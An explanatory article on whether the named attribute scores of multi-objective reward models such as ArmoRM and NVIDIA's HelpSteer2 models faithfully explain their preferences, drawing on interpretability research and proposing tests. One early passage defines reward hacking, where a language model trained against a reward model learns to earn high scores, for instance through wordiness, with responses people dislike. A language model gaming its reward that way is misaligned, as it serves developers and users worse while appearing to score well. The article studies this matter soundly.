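# Whether attribute scores explain what a reward model prefers

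## How a reward model splits its score into attributes

A reward model scores responses to prompts, standing in for human judgement when developers train another language model or select among its outputs. People cannot judge every response that a language model produces during training, so they judge a sample. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgements and use its predictions for the rest of the training. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT and many later systems. To select among outputs, a developer samples several responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score.

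Most reward models return one number, which doesn't show why one response beat another. Some compute several scores, under names such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and combine them with weights into the single number that training needs. These named scores seem to explain the model's preference. For example, they might show that the preferred response did better on correctness and slightly worse on verbosity. Such an explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the preference, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be plausible without being faithful, and telling the difference takes some knowledge of how the scores are produced.

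### Learning a reward from choices

The usual training data are pairwise choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. To get from such marks to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $R(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

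$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator really made:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

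Training changes the model's parameters so as to make this loss small on average, which pushes chosen responses above rejected ones.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so any amount that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 on another. A pairwise label records only which response won, not by how much or why. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. When developers convert its ratings into pairs, a response rated 1 against one rated 5 gets the same label as a 2 against a 3.

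A reward model that isn't told why people prefer a response can learn the wrong reasons. Longer responses tend to be better, so the reward model may learn to favour length itself, and a language model trained on its rewards will then become wordy. Developers call it reward hacking when a language model earns high rewards with responses that people do not like.

### Learning scores from ratings

Annotators can instead rate each quality separately. For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4, judging every response on its own. For the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, NVIDIA engaged about 1,000 annotators, had at least three of them rate each response, and kept 21,362 responses. The HelpSteer2 guidelines define the ends of the five scales roughly as follows.

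| Attribute | Rating of 0 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless; misses the essence of the request | Extremely helpful and in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | All of it is wrong, or it never attempts the task | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and self-consistent |
| Complexity | Very easy language that children can follow | The professional language of an expert |
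| Verbosity | As concise as possible | Particularly lengthy or wordy for what the prompt asked |

The attribute names are a little misleading. Correctness includes completeness, so a response can lose points on it without containing a false statement. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it rates the whole response more than one component of quality. Verbosity is relative to the prompt, so one response may count as verbose and another of the same length as succinct. The page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, the larger of its two HelpSteer2 models, defines complexity as the intellectual depth needed to write the response, but the annotators' scale is mostly about vocabulary and sentence structure.

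These ratings are the attribute labels, and a reward model can learn to predict them by regression. The larger part of such a model is the backbone, a language model that turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Write $h(x,y)$ for the final hidden state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one). On top of the backbone sits one attribute head per attribute. In the simplest case a head is just a list of weights $w_i$, as long as the hidden state, and the attribute score is the weighted sum

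$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} h(x,y).$$

Training minimises the squared distance between the scores and the labels $a_i$, summed over the attributes:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i \big(r_i(x,y) - a_i\big)^2.$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss ties the scores to a fixed scale, so a predicted coherence of 3.5 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt. All the heads take the same hidden state as input, though, and a correctness head differs from a coherence head only in its weights $w_i$.

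### ArmoRM, step by step

Wang, Xiong and colleagues at the University of Illinois and the University of Wisconsin developed ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model). It extends the regression idea to 19 attributes and varies their weights from prompt to prompt.

The backbone is a version of Llama-3 8B, Meta's open language model with eight billion parameters, that had already been trained as a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. In a blog post, Wang, Xiong and colleagues identify it as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. They removed its output layer and froze the rest. The paper's regression formula includes the backbone's parameters among those to optimise, but in the experiments they trained only the new linear layer. Fitting a linear layer to a frozen network is called linear probing, and it takes little compute. The researchers saved the hidden states to disk and ran an ordinary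 linear regression on a CPU. The hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the 19 heads have about 78,000 weights in total. Everything else that goes into an attribute score comes from a network that had been trained to predict which response people choose.

The labels came from several public datasets.

| Dataset | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
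| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability (all of code) |
| Prometheus | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | judge-LM score |

An eighth dataset, of mathematics problems, supplied further labels for UltraFeedback's instruction-following attribute. No dataset covers all 19 attributes, so for each response the regression skipped those without a label. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and turned the true-or-false safety labels into 1 and 0. Helpfulness is in the list twice, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The researchers kept such near-duplicates apart because people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different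 rubrics. Four of the names (overall score, score, overall quality, judge-LM score) do not refer to any particular quality.

The blog post shows the heads' output for one response from the validation set. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of nine words. HelpSteer's annotators gave it 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM's scores, converted back to the 0-to-4 scale, are 2.78, 2.86, 3.48, 1.38 and 1.30. They are close to the annotators' scores on the first three attributes and rather low on the other two.

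Next comes a correction for length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues observed that most of the attribute scores correlate strongly with the verbosity score, so that any sum of them with positive weights would favour wordy responses. They therefore subtracted from each attribute score a multiple of the verbosity score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ such that } \operatorname{Corr}_{\mathcal D}(r_i', r_{\text{verb}}) = 0.$$

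Here $r_{\text{verb}}$ is the score of HelpSteer's verbosity head, $\mathcal D$ is a reference set of responses, and Corr is a measure of correlation. The paper uses UltraFeedback as the reference set and measures correlation with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of scores and ignores the distances between scores. The penalty therefore removes rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback, but it may not remove the dependence on length.

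The weights on the corrected scores come from a gating network. Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to count for a lot on a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and for little on a mathematics problem, which fixed weights cannot do. Their gating network is small, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its only input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. Its outputs are the gating weights $g_1(x), \dots, g_{19}(x)$. A final softmax step makes all of them non-negative and makes them add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

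$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

To train the gate, the researchers froze the heads as well and went back to pairwise choices, close to a million pairs from ten datasets. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one more trainable number, $\beta$, that multiplies the rewards:

$$L_{\text{gate}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})]\big).$$

The multiplier $\beta$ started at 100, probably because ArmoRM's rewards differ so little between responses. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, measured the typical gap between two responses in ArmoRM at 0.02 to 0.10, against 4 to 10 in an ordinary single-score reward model of the same size. Multiplying a gap of 0.05 by 100 raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 51% to above 99%. The gating weights are the values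 that best predicted which response was preferred, given the 19 scores from the frozen heads. No annotator stated how much honesty or coherence should count on a given prompt.

Substituting the penalty into the sum gives the number that actually multiplies each raw attribute score, its effective coefficient $c_i(x)$. For every attribute other than verbosity it equals the gating weight. For verbosity it is

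$$c_{\text{verb}}(x) = g_{\text{verb}}(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{19} g_j(x)\,\lambda_j,$$

which can be negative although no gating weight is. And because the gate ignores the response, two responses to the same prompt share the same coefficients, so the gap between their rewards splits exactly into 19 parts:

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} c_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big].$$

Each term in this sum is one attribute's contribution to the preference. People who use ArmoRM to explain why one response beat another cite the sum.

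### Fixed weights

NVIDIA's reward models have no gate. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues took two base models, Llama 3 70B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B, added a linear layer with one output for each of the five attributes, and trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings with the squared-error loss. Users can combine the five scores into a single reward with weights that are the same for every prompt. The pages for the 340B model and for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* each list a recommended set of weights. To train language models against the 70B reward model, Wang, Dong and colleagues used a third set, which leaves out complexity and verbosity.

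| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340B model | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| 70B model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 70B model, in training | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed weights, the effective coefficients are these numbers, and the contributions are easy to work out by hand. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a prompt that asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and its ratings, in the order of the table, are 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0. The other gives the same answer in a full sentence and is rated 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. With these ratings in place of predicted scores, the 340B weights put the short answer ahead by 0.49. Its higher helpfulness adds 0.30 and its lower verbosity adds 0.66, while its lower complexity subtracts 0.47. The 70B weights give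 it a lead of 0.90, and verbosity is again the largest part. Under the training weights, the lead is 0.65 and comes entirely from helpfulness. The explanation for the same win therefore depends on which weights are used.

Wang, Dong and colleagues found the two five-part sets of weights by "a search for optimal weights", which they report in connection with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They settled on the three-part set because it best separated chosen from rejected responses on those prompts. So the weights in NVIDIA's models, like those in ArmoRM, serve to predict which response is preferred and do not come from annotators.

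### Which of these models are in use

Both designs also became known through their results on RewardBench, where a reward model's score is essentially the percentage of prompts on which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. ArmoRM was first on the leaderboard when Wang, Xiong and colleagues released it in 2024. It scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. By 12 June 2024, NVIDIA's 340B model had passed it, with 92.0 against 90.8 on a version of the score that leaves out the benchmark's optional fifth category. These are no longer the highest scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which tests five reward models for social bias, lists a single-score 70B model with 95.0.

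That study nevertheless includes ArmoRM among its five models, and *reward-lens* uses it as one of two test models. In 2026 ArmoRM is useful mainly for research, as a convenient open example of a reward model with named parts. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses two of those parts on their own, the HelpSteer helpfulness head to measure helpfulness and the UltraFeedback honesty head to measure honesty. This makes sense only if each head measures the attribute it is named after.

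NVIDIA's models have fared less well. The company used to offer the 340B model as an online service. NVIDIA's *Using Reward Models* describes the service as returning attribute names with their scores, where a chatbot would return text. The service's page, *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, now says it is deprecated and tells users to move to another model. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the 70B version had 17 downloads in a month in mid-2026.

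Newer designs also score attributes separately. *Pragma-VL* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, trains a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head, freezes them, and passes their scores through a small neural network, the "metavoter", to get the final score. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a reward model for judging research questions in which each attribute has its own small Transformer network on top of a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model. Both designs are less transparent than ArmoRM, because a head that is itself a neural network is harder to inspect than a list of weights, and a network that combines scores does not in general assign each one a fixed multiplier.

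### What the makers claim

Wang, Xiong and colleagues use an example to explain what they mean by interpretability. Suppose a reward model's output can be broken down into factors, and a high score is due 40% to the response's helpfulness and 60% to its length. This would show that the model has a verbosity bias. If the model is also "steerable" ("debuggable" in the blog post), one can adjust it to base the score entirely on helpfulness, regardless of length. They also hope that people could check whether a reward model's internal decision process resembles their own.

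NVIDIA makes similar claims in a more modest tone. Wang, Dong and colleagues argued in 2023 that ratings on several attributes make a model less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for longer responses. In 2024 they added that a model with an explicit verbosity score can distinguish verbosity from overall quality. The explainability sheet for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* describes how the model works by giving its architecture and the names of its five outputs.

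The example with 40% and 60% is hypothetical. Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduce it with the word "suppose" and don't carry out such an analysis on ArmoRM anywhere in the paper. The only results they report are RewardBench scores, which measure how often the final reward picks the right response and would be the same if all 19 attributes had the wrong names. The demonstration code in the blog post multiplies the attribute scores by their effective coefficients, adds them up, and confirms that the total matches the reward to within a small tolerance. This check is almost certain to pass, because the model computes the reward as that same sum.

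## What must be true for attribute scores to explain a preference

Suppose that ArmoRM prefers one response to another and that the largest contribution comes from the correctness score. The natural conclusion is that the response won mainly because it was more correct. Getting from the arithmetic to this conclusion takes five premises:

1. The weighted attribute scores add up to the reward.
2. Each score measures the attribute in its name.
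3. It measures little else.
4. The weights express how much each attribute matters.
5. If someone changed an attribute in a response, the reward would change as the decomposition implies.

ArmoRM satisfies premise 1 by construction, and would do so even if someone filled its 19 attribute heads with random numbers. The contributions would still add up exactly under the same 19 names, but they would not explain anything.

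Training makes premise 2 more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The regression fits each score to its attribute labels, and how closely they match depends on the labels and on what the hidden state contains. The regression loss does not enforce premise 3. For example, a correctness score could rise both when a response becomes more correct and when its tone becomes more confident. If confident responses tended to get high ratings, this dependence on tone would reduce the loss, and a response could be preferred for its higher correctness score even if it stated the same facts as the other response. The verbosity penalty addresses only one such dependence, and only on average over a reference set.

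An example in the demonstration code that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published is awkward for premise 4. For a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful", the three largest effective coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. The gate learned to predict which response people choose, and these coefficients may well help with that, but it is hard to read them as what matters in a list of synonyms.

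Premise 5 is the one developers need to act on an explanation. Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped to cure verbosity bias by scoring on helpfulness alone, but this works only if the helpfulness score stays the same when a response gets longer but no more helpful. ArmoRM's training has no step that changes one attribute of a response and checks what happens to the reward.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

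Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test whether an explanation is faithful separately from whether people find it plausible. They describe a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will sound right, but they don't have to match how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads the explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the model reasoned this way.

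A breakdown into named scores is very likely to be plausible, however the numbers were produced, because "helpful", "correct" and "coherent" are the words a person would use to defend a choice between two responses.

Researchers call models like ArmoRM inherently interpretable, meaning that the explanation comes from the model's own structure rather than from a tool applied afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting this label without testing it in the same way as any other explanation.

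They also reject much of the usual evidence for faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Correct answers supplied by people don't settle it either, because they reflect what the model should have done. Improvements in users' decisions are also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would improve users' decisions, although they are unrelated to what the model relied on.

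Attribute labels are supplied answers of this kind. If a correctness score matches the annotators' correctness ratings, that supports premise 2. It doesn't settle whether premise 3 is true, because a score can match the ratings by measuring something that usually goes with correctness.

### The precedent of attention weights

Researchers have already had a long argument about a similar sort of explanation. Attention is a mechanism by which a neural network gives each word of its input a weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and people often display them as a heat map over the text and read the brightest words as the reasons for the output. In the classifiers that started the argument, the network turned each word $t$ into a hidden state $h_t$, gave it an attention weight $\alpha_t$, and computed its output as

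$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta^{\top} \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta^{\top} h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a list of trained weights. Inside the final $\sigma$ is an exact weighted sum with one term per word. Attention weights therefore satisfy their own version of premise 1.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights were faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different outputs. Neither held consistently in their experiments. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change at each word) averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weights' correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3.

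They then held the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the original weights singled out the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. By searching deliberately, they also found very different weights that singled out the word "was" and still gave the original output of 0.01. Since both sets of weights give the same output, the output is no reason to prefer the heat map that highlights "waste", even though it makes a much better story.

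The network read the text in both directions, so the hidden state at "waste" also contained information about the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspected that this weakened the correlation with the gradient measure. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. The first is that a network computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The second is that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a set of weights can be an explanation without being the only one.

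So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete alternative models to imitate the original's predictions while distributing attention differently. This partly worked. On the film reviews, one alternative had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.906, against the original's 0.902, although its attention differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. To test whether such weights were as good as the originals, they then used fixed weights in a basic classifier that saw each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from an alternative trained to differ more from the original. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter. However, a network with equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention on two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped on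 the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

The two sides ended up with fairly similar views. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the alternatives they had found should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention module might be unlikely to produce the weights they had set by hand, and that a prediction might have several acceptable explanations. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, manipulated the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that the weights are only a noisy predictor of importance. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation, and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the prediction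 changes.

Jain and Wallace's suspicion applies more strongly to reward models, because ArmoRM computes all 19 attribute scores from the same hidden state, which covers the whole prompt and response. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections set a fair standard for any critic, which is that an alternative explanation should hold for the whole model rather than for one input at a time. Such alternatives are easy to write down for a weighted sum of attribute scores, and finding them requires no training.

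### An exact sum does not fix the names

Take a reward model with two attribute scores, helpfulness and correctness, and effective coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. Define two new scores from the old ones:

$$q = \frac{r_{\text{help}} + r_{\text{corr}}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{r_{\text{help}} - r_{\text{corr}}}{2}.$$

The average $q$ could go by the name "general quality", and $d$ is half the amount by which the helpfulness score exceeds the correctness score. Since $r_{\text{help}} = q + d$ and $r_{\text{corr}} = q - d$,

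$$0.5\,r_{\text{help}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{corr}} = 0.5\,(q+d) + 0.3\,(q-d) = 0.8\,q + 0.2\,d.$$

Both sides give every response the same reward, but they lead to different explanations. Suppose one response scores 1 higher than another on both helpfulness and correctness, so its reward is 0.8 higher. In the original terms, helpfulness contributes 0.5 and correctness 0.3, so the preference is 62.5% due to helpfulness and 37.5% due to correctness. In the new terms, $q$ contributes 0.8 and $d$ contributes nothing, so the preference is due entirely to general quality. Now suppose the response scores 1 higher on helpfulness but 1 lower on correctness, so its reward is 0.2 higher. In the original terms, its higher helpfulness outweighs its lower correctness. In the new terms, the two responses tie on general quality and $d$ decides the preference.

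It is even possible to leave the correctness score alone and replace only helpfulness:

$$0.5\,r_{\text{help}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{corr}} = 1.0\,q - 0.2\,r_{\text{corr}}.$$

The correctness head and the reward are unchanged, but correctness now has a negative coefficient. A score's coefficient thus depends on which other scores are in the list. This matters for ArmoRM, whose list includes specific scores and several general ones, such as the overall score and overall quality.

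The same can be done with any number of scores. Put the $k$ attribute scores in a column $r(x,y)$, the effective coefficients in a column $c(x)$, and the weights of the heads in a matrix $W$ with one column $w_i$ per head. Then

$$R(x,y) = c(x)^{\top} r(x,y) = c(x)^{\top} W^{\top} h(x,y) = v(x)^{\top} h(x,y), \qquad v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i(x)\, w_i.$$

For a given prompt, $v(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers, and the reward is a single linear function of the hidden state. Now choose any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $A$, and set

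$$\tilde r = A\,r, \qquad \tilde c = (A^{-1})^{\top} c.$$

The new sum is $\tilde c^{\top} \tilde r = c^{\top} A^{-1} A\, r = c^{\top} r = R$. The new scores are also linear heads on the same hidden state, with weights $W A^{\top}$. The same matrix $A$ works for all prompts and responses. Since there are infinitely many invertible matrices, the same reward has infinitely many exact decompositions.

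If $A$ only rescales the scores, say by doubling one and halving its coefficient, every contribution stays the same. The contributions change when $A$ mixes scores. ArmoRM requires gating weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, but this rule doesn't single out one decomposition. For any invertible matrix $M$ with non-negative entries and columns that each add up to 1, $Mg$ is also a valid set of gating weights, and $(M^{-1})^{\top} r'$ are the corresponding corrected scores.

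When the weights are fixed, as in NVIDIA's models, $v$ is the same for every prompt. A five-score model with fixed weights gives exactly the same rewards as an ordinary reward model with one linear head.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions is unfaithful. They leave open whether the assumption is sound, and two networks could reach the same answers by different reasoning. That objection is not very convincing here, because the original model and the rewritten one share the same backbone, hidden state and $v(x)$, and differ only in how they group the arithmetic of the last layer.

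An exact sum is also weak evidence about how the score would change if an attribute changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that divide a model's output among its input features. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for some baseline, much as ArmoRM's contributions add up to the difference between two responses' scores. It is linear if, for a model without interactions between features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. The paper proves that for reasonably flexible models, methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature raises the output. A feature with zero attribution may still affect the output strongly.

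Linear models are an exception, and ArmoRM's reward is linear in the attribute scores. If one score rises by 0.1 and the other 18 stay fixed, the reward changes by 0.1 times that score's coefficient. But people edit the text, not the scores, and a network with eight billion parameters computes the scores from the text. The exception therefore doesn't establish premise 5.

### Whether the labels anchor the names

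The obvious reply is that $q$ and $d$ are inventions, whereas the correctness head got its name from the correctness ratings it learned to predict. This is a good reply. Because ArmoRM's backbone is frozen, each head is a separate linear regression. Put the hidden states of the responses with a label for attribute $i$ in the rows of a matrix $H$, and the labels in a column $a_i$. Leaving out the constant term, and assuming that the responses are varied enough for a unique solution, the head is

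$$w_i = (H^{\top} H)^{-1} H^{\top} a_i.$$

The correctness head is trained only on correctness labels, whereas a head for $q$ would have to predict the average of two ratings. So although all the rewritings give the same reward, only one of them fits the labels best under the original names. The attention weights in the classifiers above were not constrained in this way, because no labels specified what weight "waste" should receive.

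However, the formula also shows how much depends on the labels. The head is a linear function of $a_i$. If the correctness ratings are the sum of a judgement of correctness $t_i$ and a general impression of the response $s$, then

$$w_i = (H^{\top} H)^{-1} H^{\top} t_i + (H^{\top} H)^{-1} H^{\top} s,$$

and the head predicts both parts as well as the hidden state allows. The name attaches to whatever the annotators really rated.

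For the reply to work, then, annotators have to judge each attribute without being influenced by the others. The ratings for different attributes also have to differ. If every response had the same rating for helpfulness as for correctness, the two heads would be identical, and in practice such ratings tend to be correlated. Finally, the responses annotators rated have to resemble the ones the model will score. ArmoRM's code-complexity head was trained only on answers to programming tasks. Nobody has rated the code complexity of a list of synonyms, so there are no labels to support that score on the prompt where it has the largest coefficient.

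Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give exact conditions for when a human name fits a learned score. They imagine a person who can adjust each attribute separately. If the person keeps correctness fixed, the correctness score must not change, however much the person adjusts the other attributes. As the person increases correctness, the score must, on average, either always rise or always fall. These conditions are precise versions of premises 3 and 2, respectively.

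The conditions allow attributes to be correlated. Colour and shape may go together in a collection of pictures, and one can still repaint an object without changing its shape. It is less clear that helpfulness and correctness can be changed independently in this way. A wrong answer to a factual question is usually unhelpful because it is wrong, so a helpfulness score that falls with correctness may be measuring exactly what it should. Marconato and colleagues also cover cases in which the human concepts influence each other, and it is too strict to call every such dependence leakage.

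They say that supervision with labels is "no panacea". A score can fit its own labels and still carry information about other attributes, and its accuracy on those labels won't show this. They add that labels from an existing dataset may use a familiar name for an unfamiliar meaning. For example, HelpSteer's correctness label also covers completeness.

### What would test each premise

| Premise | Test | Result that would count against it |
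|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the reward | Recompute the reward from the scores and effective coefficients | The totals differ |
| Each score measures its attribute | Compare scores with new ratings of responses that are good on one attribute and bad on another | The correctness score follows the helpfulness ratings as closely as the correctness ratings |
| It measures little else | Change length, tone or another attribute and keep the named one fixed | The score moves |
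| The weights express importance | Replace the learned weights with equal ones, or retrain the gate from a different random start | Equal weights predict preferences just as well, or the weights change a lot and the preferences do not |
| Changing an attribute has the implied effect | Edit one attribute in the text and score the response again | The reward moves by a different amount, or through other scores |

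Both tests of the weights follow Wiegreffe and Pinter, who used equal weights to check whether a network needed its attention, and repeated training runs to see how much attention varies by chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports that rankings of feature importance were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. It attributes this to correlated features, which can swap places in the ranking after retraining. The preprint does not cover reward models, but attribute scores are also correlated, so their weights may change with retraining too.

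Each of these tests can give a graded result. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a search for counterexamples will always find some, and they prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. For example, ArmoRM's safety score might explain preferences well on dangerous prompts while its correctness score explains them badly on factual questions.

Editing the text and scoring it again is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to query the model many times instead of inferring its behaviour from attributions. After any edit, the changes in the 19 attribute scores, each multiplied by its coefficient, add up to the change in reward by construction, so a match between the two totals is no evidence for premise 5. If someone corrects a false date in a response and changes nothing else, the relevant evidence is how much of the change in reward came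 through the correctness score and how much through the other 18.

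## Why helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores move together

NVIDIA's published statistics show how closely its annotators' helpfulness and correctness ratings matched. If the ratings had been identical, the two heads would have been identical too. Wang, Dong and colleagues reported the Pearson correlation between each attribute's ratings and helpfulness in HelpSteer, and their HelpSteer2 paper does the same for the newer dataset. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two ratings rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

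| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

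In HelpSteer2, only correctness ratings come close to duplicating helpfulness ratings. Based on squared correlations, helpfulness shares 89% of its variance with correctness, 25% with coherence and under 1% with verbosity.

Stronger models wrote the responses in HelpSteer2, and the mean coherence rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, which left coherence less room to vary. Wang, Dong and colleagues think this is why the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell, and their other figures support this explanation. The correlation and the standard deviations give the slope of the best-fitting line, which is how many points of helpfulness go with one extra point of coherence. The slope is 0.81 in HelpSteer and 0.97 in HelpSteer2, so a lapse in coherence goes with at least as large a loss of helpfulness in the newer data, but fewer responses have such lapses.

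Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness became more strongly correlated with helpfulness because facts matter more once nearly every response is coherent. The responses in HelpSteer2 also differ more in quality, and at least three annotators, rather than one, rated each response. Both changes may have strengthened the correlation, the second by reducing the random error that weakens it.

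Coherence and correctness are also more closely related than they appear in the table. Wang, Dong and colleagues predicted helpfulness in HelpSteer from the other four attributes, which together accounted for 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of 0.8525), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only 0.3 percentage points. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, so it can add this little only if it mostly repeats information already in the correctness ratings. These figures imply that coherence and correctness correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in HelpSteer.

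### Good responses and overlapping definitions

The scores correlate partly because the responses themselves differ in overall quality. Models with between 8 billion and 340 billion parameters wrote most of HelpSteer2's responses, and a stronger model usually makes fewer factual errors and misreads fewer requests. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that better responses tend to improve on several attributes at once. Correctness also makes a response more helpful.

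Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a language model on HelpSteer2 response pairs, treating the more helpful response in each pair as the preferred one and leaving out the correctness labels. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models favour true answers over false ones, rose from 0.6025 to 0.6321. They attribute this to the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness.

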